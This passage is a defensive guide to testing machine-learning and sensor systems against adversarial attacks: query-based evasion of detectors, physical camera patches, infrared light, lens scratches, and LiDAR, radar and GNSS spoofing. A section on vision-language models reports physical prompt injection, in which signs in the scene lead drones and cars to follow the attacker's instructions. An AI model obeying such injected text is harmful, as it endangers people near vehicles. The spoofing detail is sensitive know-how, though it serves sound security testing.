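Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to get a surrogate. One is to query the target and train the surrogate on its answers. The other is to train several models on similar data, without querying the target, and look for an attack that fools them all. Researchers used a surrogate to evade an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, as a demonstration rather than a criminal attack.

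Attacks developed on a surrogate do not transfer reliably to the target. Lee and colleagues note that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's, and Liu and colleagues add that attacks succeed less often when the two models have different architectures. These mismatches may help explain why most of the stickers in the rooftop test failed. Some attacks therefore use the surrogate only to choose a promising direction, then correct it with a few queries to the target.

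### Matching defences to leaks

Each common defence makes one kind of learning slower or more expensive, and leaves others open.

| Defence | Leak it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Return a label or a rounded score | Exact scores, which reveal a linear model in d + 1 queries | Searches that need only labels |
| Distort or randomise the scores | Step-by-step searches that follow the score | Searches that need only labels |
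| Delay the response | Fast feedback between one test and the next | Patient attackers, and responses that cannot wait, such as braking |
| Limit queries or refusals per account | Long searches from one account | Attackers with many accounts |
| Detect similar queries | Searches that send many variants of one input | Disguised queries, short searches and surrogates |

Delaying answers slows an attacker most when each test depends on the previous answer. If the bank in the earlier example reported refusals only once a day, an attacker with one card would need ten days to find the limit. An attacker with nine cards could test nine amounts at once, cut the range to a tenth each day and finish in three days.

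A 2022 defence called AAA distorts a model's scores so that, within each small interval, an attacker's progress looks like failure. Fu and colleagues defeated it with an attack that switches between seeking lower and higher scores whenever progress stops. On one network, this switching reduced accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 17.5% for the basic version of AAA, and from 61.7% to 41.5% for a version its inventors had designed to resist such reversals.

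The replacement, published in February 2026, divides the scores into narrow strips and alternates between a mapping that preserves the order of the scores and one that reverses it. As a result, an attacker can't succeed for long by seeking either lower or higher scores. Accuracy never fell below 60.9% across the three networks and four attack tactics tested.

That figure may overstate the defence's strength. It comes from an attack that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. The same attack left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so the defence made little difference. The attack was weak, and a stronger one with the same tolerance for misleading scores might do much more damage. Fu and colleagues also state that their defence has no effect on attackers who use only labels, because it never changes the label. Such attackers now often need only a few dozen queries,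 so distorting an image classifier's scores gains the defender little.

### The contest over query detection

An attacker searching for an input that fools the system usually sends many slightly different versions of one input. In stateful detection, the system stores earlier queries and looks for this pattern. A detector from 2020 compared queries within each account, so an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, compares queries across all accounts. It rounds an image's pixel values coarsely, divides the image into short strips and computes a hash of each strip, a short code that is the same for identical strips. Blacklight flags a query if enough of its hashes match those of an earlier query.

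Innocent queries can also be similar to one another. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of successive stills from fixed cameras. With its default settings for large photographs, Blacklight flagged 96 of the sequences as attacks. When they tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the sequences but caught only 41 of 100 real attacks, down from all 100 with the default settings.

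Attackers also adapted. OARS, a method from 2023, first tests the detector to find how much random noise makes two queries look unrelated, then adds that much noise to every query of an ordinary attack. In Lee and colleagues' tests on large photographs, two older attacks combined with OARS succeeded against Blacklight in 35% and 55% of cases, though they needed tens of thousands of queries. Lee and colleagues also found an easier way to evade Blacklight by altering a single pixel in each strip, which changes the hashes while leaving the picture almost the same.

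In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that Blacklight detected none of their attacks, which added random noise to the queries and used at most 100 queries per image. Blacklight caught five of six other attacks every time and the sixth 95% of the time, after an average of 2 to 11 queries. Although it went undetected, the new attack produced a wrong label for only 41% to 43% of the images.

The comparison also favours the new attack because the rival attacks ran without added noise. When Liu and colleagues left the noise out of their own attack, Blacklight detected the attack about 77% of the time. Much of the difference may therefore come from the noise, which an attacker could add to other methods.

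In June 2026, Lee and colleagues published a two-phase detector to counter this kind of evasion. The first phase looks for similar queries, using coarser rounding than Blacklight and secret random choices that make the comparison harder to predict. It deliberately flags too much. The second phase examines how the model's scores change over a flagged sequence. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so successive scores tend to be correlated, while scores for stills from a fixed camera should vary independently. The detector separates the two with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for such correlation.

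In the paper's tests, the detector caught all 100 attack sequences and flagged none of the 100 camera sequences. The older attacks using OARS never succeeded against the detector's first phase, even with 50,000 queries.

Lee and colleagues did not test their detector against the January attack, and it may not stop it. On large photographs, the detector needed an average of 45 queries to identify an attack, and its second phase examines only sequences of at least 15 queries. Liu and colleagues' attack fooled the same type of network on 39.5% of images within 20 queries and on 55% within 50. Even if the detector recognised the disguised queries as similar, the alarm would often come after the attacker had finished. A late alarm might still help the defender close the account or investigate what the attacker had learned.

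The second phase could also raise false alarms in a moving vehicle. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign fills more of the image, and the model's score for it will probably rise from frame to frame. The scores would then be correlated even without an attack. Anyone who adopts this method should first measure its false alarms on recordings from the actual product.

### When the attacker owns a copy

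Query limits, delays and detectors all depend on the defender seeing the tests. An attacker who buys the car, drone or camera can test it in private, so the defender has no account to close or log to search. The attacker can repeat a test a thousand times and, as with the rooftop stickers, use the result against every unit of the same product. The same is true of a model that runs inside a phone app or that anyone can download.

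The bank is in a better position because its fraud model runs only on its own servers, so an attacker has to send every test through them. That advantage shrinks if the bank buys the model from a supplier that also sells it to others, since the attacker may be able to practise on the system of another, less careful buyer.

A company whose product is on sale should assume that attackers will find any triggers that exist. Updates shorten the time a discovered trigger keeps working, but the attacker's copy usually gets the updates too. The product therefore needs defenses that work when the false input arrives: a model that is harder to fool, checks on the input, and other sensors that the attacker must fool at the same time.

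### Auditing the leaks

An audit begins with a list of every response an outsider can observe, including unintended ones. For the card check, the list includes approval and refusal, the wording of the refusal, how long the decision takes, a request for extra confirmation, a blocked card and a phone call from an investigator. For a car, it includes braking, slowing down, changing lanes and any sign on the dashboard. The auditor notes who can see each response, how soon they can see it, and how much money or effort each observation takes.

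The auditor next estimates how many queries it takes to turn each response into a working trigger. The formulas above cover single limits and linear models. Image classifiers have no reliable formula, so the auditor has to run current attacks and plot the success rate against the number of queries.

The defender then has to compare this estimate with the number of tests an outsider can run. Suppose a bank's fraud model is roughly linear in the five features that a fraudster can set. Finding its boundary from approvals and refusals takes about 5 × 10 = 50 tests, about half of which will be refusals. If the bank blocks a card at the third refusal, a fraudster with 20 stolen cards can get up to 60 refusals, more than twice the 25 or so needed, so the limit per card doesn't protect the model. The bank could link cards that appear at the same merchant or on the same device, and set a limit of,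 say, ten refusals for the whole group.

A query limit alone may be useless for protecting an image classifier. One version of Liu and colleagues' attack fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5% of images with five queries and on 37% with ten, and few services could limit a customer to five images.

The alarm should go off well before the budget runs out, and the auditor should test it on ordinary traffic as well as on attacks. Lee and colleagues' test for correlated scores, at the setting they chose, wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sequences. A service that tested 10,000 innocent sequences a day would get 200 false alarms, which may be more than its staff can investigate. The auditor should include attacks with added noise and record whether the alarm came before or after the first successful attack. If outsiders can buy the product, the budget for that row of the audit is unlimited, and the next step is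 to test the model and its sensors directly.

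## Testing cameras against altered scenes

Direct testing usually starts with the cameras, because an attacker can alter the scene in front of them with paper, tape or a lamp. Patterns that work on a screen often fail outdoors, so the tester has to reproduce both the altered scene and the conditions in which the product is used.

### Making one pattern work from many views

The simplest attacks calculate a pattern for one exact set of pixel values, but a camera on a moving car never records the same values twice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) attributes this variation mainly to the camera's position and properties, the lighting, objects that hide part of the adversarial patch, and bending of the patch. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recounts that early attempts at physical attacks failed often enough for some researchers to conclude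 that such attacks were no threat.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way around this, which they named expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ that gives the attacker's chosen label y the highest probability. The new method considers a whole range T of possible views. Each view is a function t that turns the pattern into the picture the camera would take, for example from further away, at an angle or in dim light. The attacker then looks for the x′ that maximises

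E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

E is the average over views t drawn from T. The first term is the average log-probability of the attacker's label. In the second term, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original object x in the same view, and λ sets the weight of that difference. A computer can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a few dozen at random and improves the pattern for those.

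The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly in some views. Suppose pattern A produces the attacker's label with probability 0.99 at 10 metres but only 0.05 at 20 and 30 metres, while pattern B reaches 0.6 at all three distances. The average log-probability is −2.0 for A and −0.5 for B, so the method ranks B higher.

Athalye and colleagues modelled camera noise, lighting and printing errors along with the viewpoint, and 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. Of 100 photos taken from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle" and 2 "turtle", and gave the other 16 a different wrong label. A baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 photos. The researchers had full access to the one classifier they tested.

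A pattern that must work across a wider range of views generally has to be more visible, and simulating too many effects can keep the calculation from finding a pattern. The attack can still fail under conditions the attacker did not simulate, such as colour shifts from printing, lower contrast in fog, or reflections of the sky on a wet surface.

Cameras also capture less detail at a distance. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 centimetres across spans about 125 pixels at 10 metres but only 31 at 40 metres. A 5-centimetre detail in a sticker shrinks from 8 pixels to 2, and motion blur can smear it further. Large blocks of colour survive distance and blur better than fine texture.

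### Stickers and tape on signs

The best-known physical attack is Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 stop-sign experiment. They optimised black and white stickers to work across different distances, angles and lighting, much as in expectation over transformation. In video from a moving car, their classifier labelled the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in about 85% of frames. The classifier only labelled images and did not control a vehicle, although ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* describes the stickers as setting an automated car in motion.

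In 2020 the security company McAfee got a car to speed up by putting electrical tape on a speed-limit sign. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that the trick worked on two 2016 Tesla models with cameras from the supplier Mobileye, but not on Mobileye's latest camera. A product's resistance can therefore change between generations. The rooftop test of four commercial cars also found large differences between models of similar age.

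Patches can also be put on things other than signs. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, mentions a T-shirt print that hides its wearer. A weakness of all such patches is that they stay in view. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) points out that road users are likely to notice something that covers a traffic sign for a long time.

### Light that people cannot see

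An attacker can project a pattern onto a sign instead of attaching a visible patch. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected patterns onto signs in infrared light, which many camera sensors detect but people cannot see. An infrared filter would block the light, but many manufacturers leave it out because it adds cost and makes the camera worse in low light.

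Daylight weakens the attack. The table shows simulated results for a small classifier of German traffic signs. Lux is a unit for the light that falls on a surface.

| Ambient light | Higher speed limit read as the lowest | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96% | 76% |
| 2,000 lux | 92% | 69% |
| 4,000 lux | 41% | 15% |
| 5,000 lux | 5% | 1% |

In physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues reached success rates of up to 100% in some settings, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. Their lamp produced clearly visible patterns in ambient light of up to 1,100 lux. Daylight commonly exceeds 10,000 lux even in the shade, so the results matter most at dusk, at night, and in tunnels and covered car parks.

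Some light attacks change over time, and a tester who shines only a steady light at a sign will miss them. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an attack that places an infrared display on a sign, which the attacker can reconfigure and trigger at a chosen moment. GhostStripe, a 2024 attack, uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see but disturb a camera that reads its image row by row. Schneier's *New Attack Against Self-Driving Car AI* (2024) quotes a description of two versions of GhostStripe. One tracks the car and adjusts the flicker to its position, and the other also needs a device on the camera's power wire.

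An attacker can also aim light at the camera itself. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) shows that an attacker can use lens flare and automatic exposure to create false objects from a distance. Zhang and colleagues list a projected pattern that slows the detector and works in the dark, so testers should record response times as well as labels. Testing thermal cameras requires hot objects instead of lamps. heise online's *Study* reports that University of Florida researchers found three weaknesses in how these cameras process images. A heat source in the scene can trigger each of them, whether or not someone put it there on purpose.

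### Tampering with the lens

A patch on a camera lens affects one car wherever it goes, rather than every car that passes a patched sign. The attacker has to touch the car, but only once and perhaps only briefly while it is parked.

In August 2026 Calipari, Kühr and colleagues presented the Perspective-Shift Attack, in which the attacker puts a specific tape over a camera or LiDAR. The work received a best-paper award at a USENIX symposium on vehicle security, according to Calipari's profile page at the Technical University of Munich (*M.Sc. Marco Calipari*). Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that both sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. A tester should find out whether the car itself detects the tape.

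Damage to a lens can have the same effect and looks more like ordinary wear. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) calculated where to scratch a lens or its cover so that a bright light, such as an oncoming headlight, leaves a streak across the image. The streak causes errors in models that estimate distance from a single camera. In digital tests on recorded driving data, the scratches made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or up to 36% farther away.

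The experiment is a good example for other testers because of its controls. Random scratches shifted one model's night-time estimates by only 3%, compared with 32% for the optimised scratch, so most of the effect came from the scratch's design. But random scratches caused an 8% shift on another model, which suggests that ordinary wear is worth testing separately.

For the physical test, He and colleagues placed two cameras side by side, scratched the cover of one, and had a car drive towards them. In the worst case, the scratch made a car about 20 metres away appear about 26 metres away. Two undamaged cameras disagreed by at most 5.7% on average, and a scratched cover shifted the estimate by no more than 1.6% on average when the car's lights were off. These checks rule out camera noise and the mere presence of the cover as explanations.

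A second camera did not help in a separate test. When one lens of a stereo camera was scratched, the system reported a surface 21 metres away as 2 metres away. However, the attack depends on the viewing angle. On scenes and vehicles not used to design the scratch, it kept between 24% and 92% of its effect. The cameras were stationary in all the physical tests, so the results do not show how a moving car would react.

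### Crude decoys

Decoys can be made without any calculation. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, described photos of Russian aircraft parked with tyres on their wings. She said the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Models that match images against stored examples rely on a plane's outline and surface, and the tyres break up both. Her remark is informed testimony but not a measurement, and observers had earlier suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones.

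A decoy can attract attention to the wrong target, rather than hide the real one as the tyres do. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a simulated drone searched for a Santa Cruz police patrol car in a scene containing an unmarked police car and a black civilian sports car. When the researchers added the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to the sports car, the drone's model identified it as the patrol car and cited the words as evidence in its explanation.

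### Signs that give orders

That drone used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds in text. Such a model can read writing in the scene and may treat it as an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

To design their signs, Burbano and colleagues first used a language model to generate short phrases and refine them based on the target model's responses. An optimiser then chose the combination of phrase and colours that worked best across many images. The attacker needed to know the task and the system's standing instructions but not the model's inner workings.

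The researchers tested a proprietary model, GPT-4o, and an open one, InternVL2.5. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the driving task, a car had to choose an action based on real street photos. In the robot car task, another vehicle blocked the path of a small physical car, and the printed sign was meant to make the car drive on. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

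| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Search for police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving decision | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL chose the attacker's driving action in a third of cases even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect came from the sign. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the robot car might collide if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because of the sign.

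These figures measure model outputs. The researchers also let the model's choice control the drone in a flight simulator. The drone landed on the safe roof in every run without the sign, but on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with the sign.

The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, but both made the attack more effective. In the landing task, suitable phrases in plain colours fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised that to 73%. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, so a bystander might not understand the sign.

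For the control in the robot-car test, the researchers removed both the sign and the object it was attached to, instead of replacing the sign with a neutral one. Some of the effect could therefore come from having any large sign in view, regardless of its wording. GPT-4o's explanations quote the sign's words, which suggests that this part of the effect is small.

An attacker may not need to know the task. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can neither see the user's request nor query the deployed system. The attacker selects phrases in advance and places them where the model's attention is likely to fall. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated cases. It also succeeded in over 80% of cases on a ground robot with changes in distance, text rotation, lighting and blur.

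A car cannot safely ignore all writing, because it has to obey road signs and people who direct traffic with boards. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) used edited street photos to test whether models ignore irrelevant writing and obey relevant writing. An unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement but drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

According to The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* (2026), these attacks don't necessarily endanger existing autonomous vehicles yet. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are mostly too slow to control a car directly and serve as auxiliary components. An attack could still cause harm where such a component advises the planner, as Waymo's does in rare scenes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a tester needs new figures for the model the product runs now.

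### A camera test plan

A test should cover every type of attack the product could face, each with a harmless counterpart. The counterpart shows whether the attack works because of its design or whether any change to the scene would have had the same effect.

| Family | What to test | Benign control |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | One patch optimised on the product's own model and one on a surrogate | An ordinary sticker of the same size in the same place |
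| Light | Steady, flickering and switched patterns, visible and infrared | The same lamp without a pattern |
| Lens | Tape, and a cover with designed scratches | A clean cover, plain clear tape and random scratches |
| Decoy | Real targets with objects laid on them, and cheap imitations | The same objects next to the target |
| Text | Signs with instructions that fit the task | Signs of the same size with irrelevant text, and genuine road signs |

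If the ordinary sticker hides the sign as often as the optimised patch does, the product still has a fault. An attacker can exploit it more easily, and dirt or snow might trigger it by accident.

**Distance and speed.** Each run should begin beyond the distance at which the system recognises the unaltered object and continue until the vehicle has passed it. The important distance is where the vehicle has to act. A car at speed v that takes time r to respond and slows at rate a needs

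D = v × r + v² / (2a).

With half a second to respond and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance D is about 16 metres at 30 km/h and 39 metres at 50 km/h. A patch that hides a stop sign only within 15 metres may have no effect at either speed, because the car should already be braking by then, especially if it remembers the sign. The tester should use a closed track and test at least a low speed, a typical speed and the highest speed the product allows.

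A reasonable minimum is to test in full daylight, at dusk, and at night with headlights. The tester should measure the light falling on the object, because outdoor light can range from a few lux to 100,000. Extra runs with wet surfaces and low sun are worthwhile if the product will be used in those conditions.

The tester should set two criteria for a successful attack before the first run and report them separately. One is a model error, such as a missing or wrong label at a given distance. The other is a wrong action by the whole system, such as crossing the stop line. Late, hard braking needs its own category, since the car stops where it should but may be hit from behind.

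A few test runs are enough to find a strong attack but not to rule one out. If an attack fails in every run, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below 63% after 3 runs, 26% after 10, and 10% after 30. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 runs.

Testing in two stages keeps the work manageable. Suppose a tester has ten objects, including controls, and tries each one three times in every combination of three lighting conditions and three speeds, for a total of 270 drives. An attack that works half the time in just one of these combinations has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once there. The tester then drives another 30 times with each of the two most successful attacks and with an ordinary sticker, in the conditions where the attacks worked best. At five minutes per drive, all 360 drives take 30 hours.

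The second stage needs fresh runs because the first selects lucky results along with real ones. If a patch then hides the sign in 12 of 30 drives and an ordinary sticker hides it in 2 of 30, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If the sticker hides it in 9, the gap could easily be luck. These calculations assume independent runs, so the tester should spread them over several days and use more than one print of each patch.

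Some testers use only digital images, which can overstate or understate how well an attack works. The RAND team's patches worked better on screen than in print, whereas Zimmer and colleagues found that their infrared patterns worked every time in real images and in 88% to 94% of cases in simulation.

Some studies test an attack on a single image. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a landing sign for one image, it fooled GPT-4o 84% of the time on the images used for the design and 48% of the time on new ones. A sign designed for many images fooled it 73% of the time on the design images and 71% on new ones. Testing the first sign on its own image would have overstated the danger, but trying only that sign on new images would have missed the more effective attack.

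A test result for one model is weak evidence of how another will perform. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, patterns for sign classifiers succeeded more than 95% of the time on the model they were designed for and 56% to 77% of the time on others. Test reports should name the camera, the model and the software version, and testers should repeat at least the second stage after an update to any of them. Products that combine cameras with LiDAR also need tests in which one object attacks both sensors. Certified patch defences need tests with patches at and above the size that the guarantee covers.

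## Testing ranging and positioning sensors against false signals

Ranging and positioning sensors detect an expected signal, such as the echo of a laser pulse or a satellite's broadcast, and calculate a distance, speed or position from it. They identify the signal mainly by its form, so they also accept a false signal of the same form. The measurement is then wrong before it reaches any learned model, so making the model more robust is at best a partial remedy.

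### How LiDAR turns time into distance

A LiDAR sends out a short laser pulse and times the echo. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time between pulse and echo. A wall 30 metres away returns an echo after 200 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds before the echo, the LiDAR places the wall 15 metres too close. A strong false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds late can push the wall back by the same amount. As Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, explain, the sensor repeats the measurement at many horizontal and vertical angles to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points in which software then looks for cars and people.

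In an appearing attack, the attacker adds enough false points to form an object. In a hiding attack, the attacker moves or scatters the points of a real object until the software no longer recognises it.

Creating phantom objects requires good timing. A device that responds to the LiDAR's pulse can only create points at its own distance or further away, because the pulse takes time to reach it. To put a phantom closer to the car than itself, the device has to fire before the pulse arrives, so it must predict when and in which direction the LiDAR will fire. Early LiDARs fired in a fixed pattern, which made this prediction possible.

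### What newer LiDARs stop

Many newer LiDARs randomize their firing times. If an attacker's predictions of these times are off by up to 100 nanoseconds either way, the false points scatter over 30 metres of depth and no longer look like a car. In Guesmi and Shafique's comparison of nine LiDARs, five of the six newer models have this feature and none of the three first-generation models do.

Random timing does little against a hiding attack, which doesn't need precise timing. The attacker sends the LiDAR a rapid stream of strong pulses, and in each direction the sensor accepts one of them in place of the true echo, so the object's points end up at random distances.

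Pulse fingerprinting makes flooding harder. The LiDAR appears to send its pulses in pairs, with a gap that changes from pair to pair, and to accept only echoes with the right gap. Manufacturers have not published the details, so this description rests on measurements. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a study presented in 2025, model the chance that a flood matches the gap by luck as

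min(1, T_tol / T_att),

where T_tol is the timing error that the LiDAR tolerates and T_att is the time between the attacker's pulses. Halving the tolerance therefore forces the attacker to send pulses twice as fast. That heats the laser and weakens its pulses, which must be stronger than the real echo to replace it.

An earlier flooding attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues improved on it by firing the laser only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In indoor tests at close range, they removed all the points in the target area on one LiDAR with fingerprinting and 96% on another. A third model's fingerprinting was so simple that ordinary flooding got past it.

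Fingerprinting still limits how much an attacker can hide. On the second LiDAR, widening the target area from 20 to 60 degrees cut the share of removed points from 96% to 38%, because the laser had less time to cool. Manufacturers can't freely lengthen the code, because extra pulses raise the total laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and using power for codes shortens the sensor's range. Manufacturers also introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, not to resist attackers.

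### A pedestrian hidden from a moving car

Most earlier experiments used stationary LiDARs at distances of 15 metres or less. Sato and colleagues built a system that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and keeps aiming at it as the car approaches. They tested it on a private road at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, with the attacking equipment 10 metres beyond. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the equipment.

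The headline success rate of at least 96% at 60 km/h, until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, was for a LiDAR with random timing but no listed fingerprinting. The researchers repeated the test on a LiDAR with fingerprinting, and the table gives the results for both at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: detected without attack | No fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success |
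|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result for the first LiDAR is clear because its software nearly always detected the nearby pedestrian without an attack. With the second, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres even without an attack. If every missed pedestrian counts as a success, the attack had no measurable effect at that distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in the success rate to 50% to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, and they expect a better receiver to fix this. Anyone repeating the experiment should choose detection software that works reliably on the unattacked scene.

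The 20-metre mark is the braking distance at 60 km/h and excludes the distance the car travels before it starts braking. With a half-second response time, the car needs about 28 metres to stop. If it first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres, it would still be moving at almost 40 km/h when it reached them. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second makes about six scans as the car moves from 30 to 20 metres away. If the pedestrian had an independent 96% chance of staying hidden in each scan, they would stay hidden through all six about 78% of the time.

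Driving software did not control the car in these runs, so the researchers also tested a small vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, with a first-generation LiDAR. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under the hiding attack it drove into the mock car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there until the attack ended. Few LiDAR studies have shown an attack making a whole driving system act wrongly, as these tests did. But no one has yet publicly shown these effects on a self-driving car at road speed with a modern LiDAR.

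The parts for the attack cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop cost another $11,400. The attacker also needs a straight, flat stretch of road and has to know the height of the LiDAR. This is a lot of money and effort to cause one crash, but the attacker could reuse the equipment on other cars.

Flooding leaves a distinctive cloud of random points, and Sato and colleagues suggest that software should recognise it and slow the car. A LiDAR test should therefore record both whether the object disappears and whether the sensor reports a fault. A second LiDAR of the same model, pointed at the first, is a good benign control because ordinary traffic produces the same interference.

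### Radar

Most car radars send a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, then compare it with the echo. The difference in frequency gives the distance, and changes from one sweep to the next give the object's speed relative to the car. An attacker can create a false object by returning a delayed copy of the wave. The attacker has an advantage in signal strength, because a true echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance and a one-way signal weakens only with the square. Timing is harder, because the false signal must match the radar's sweep, and its distance and speed must agree over many sweeps or the tracking software may reject it. Radars that vary their sweeps at random make this harder still. The attack also needs equipment that works at the very high frequencies car radars use, which few hobbyists can manage. Testers should start with a metal reflector at the roadside, which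 is far cheaper.

### Motion sensors

Drones, phones and cars measure rotation and acceleration with tiny vibrating or spring-mounted structures on a chip. Sound at the right pitch can make such a structure resonate, so that the sensor registers movement that did not happen. The pitch differs between models and shifts with temperature, the sound fades with distance, and a case or soft mounting absorbs much of it. An attacker at a distance is therefore more likely to disturb a drone than to steer it. Because no radio transmitter can reach them, motion sensors remain useful against false satellite signals, but only for a short time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration causes a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds. The error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten, so the system soon needs a position measurement from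 another source to correct it.

### Why satellite signals are easy to imitate

A GNSS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. For each satellite i it measures

ρᵢ = (distance to satellite i) + c × b,

where b is the error of the receiver's own clock. Three unknown coordinates and one unknown clock error need four equations. The light-speed signal travels one way here, so an error of 100 nanoseconds in one arrival time changes that distance by 30 metres.

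The navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. Signal power falls with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas, a transmitter one kilometre away needs only about a four-hundred-millionth of a satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver. The format of the open civil signals is public, and most carry no proof of where they came from.

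In jamming, an attacker overwhelms the satellite signals with radio noise. The receiver loses satellites and then its position, or the position freezes or jumps about. The system at least has a chance to detect that it has no position.

Crude spoofing replaces the true signals with stronger false ones that are not aligned with them. The receiver may lose its position for a moment and then report one many kilometres away. The new position is often absurd, such as an airport for a ship, so a check on jumps or speeds will catch it. If every receiver in the area picks up the same false signals, they may all report the same position.

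A gradual takeover starts with false signals that match the true ones in timing and strength. The attacker slightly raises the power of the false signals until the receiver follows them, then shifts them little by little. Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) note that earlier demonstrations led ships off course this way without any alarm or loss of signal, and that the drift can look like the effect of wind or current. A helmsman or autopilot that corrects for this apparent drift then steers the ship off its planned line. A gradual takeover requires far more skill than the crude version because the attacker must know quite precisely where the receiver is. Input checks are needed to catch the drift, since the receiver alone may show nothing unusual.

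The GPS researcher Todd Humphreys built the first publicly acknowledged GPS spoofer in 2008. A retrospective from his Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas, RNL (2026), describes later demonstrations in which the team moved a superyacht a mile off course and made an $80,000 drone drop towards the ground.

Two receivers mounted apart on one vehicle can expose crude spoofing if both suddenly report the same position. But Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS-WASP*, spoofed two receivers while keeping the distance between their reported positions correct to within 0.97 metres on average, for locations a kilometre from the reference point. A supplier who relies on a pair of receivers should therefore test them against spoofed signals that preserve this distance.

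### Ships in impossible places

In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. According to Georgia Tech (2026), its displayed position had jumped hundreds of miles south and then moved off in a new direction, which disoriented the crew. The salvage took more than five weeks, and the damage ran to millions of dollars. A jump that large is crude spoofing and should have been easy to spot, but a crew that knows the displayed position is false still has to work out where the ship is. Many ships no longer carry paper charts, and mariners told the researchers that their security training dealt almost entirely with phishing emails and USB drives.

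Researchers at the same university have measured how common such interference is. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity and GPS position to other ships and to satellites. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

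The researchers looked for movement that no ship could make. They used a standard tracking method, the Kalman filter, to predict each ship's next position from its recent course and speed. They flagged a report if it differed from the prediction by more than 5 kilometres, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. The first rule uses a residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted from other evidence. The researchers counted an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in half an hour broke one of these rules.

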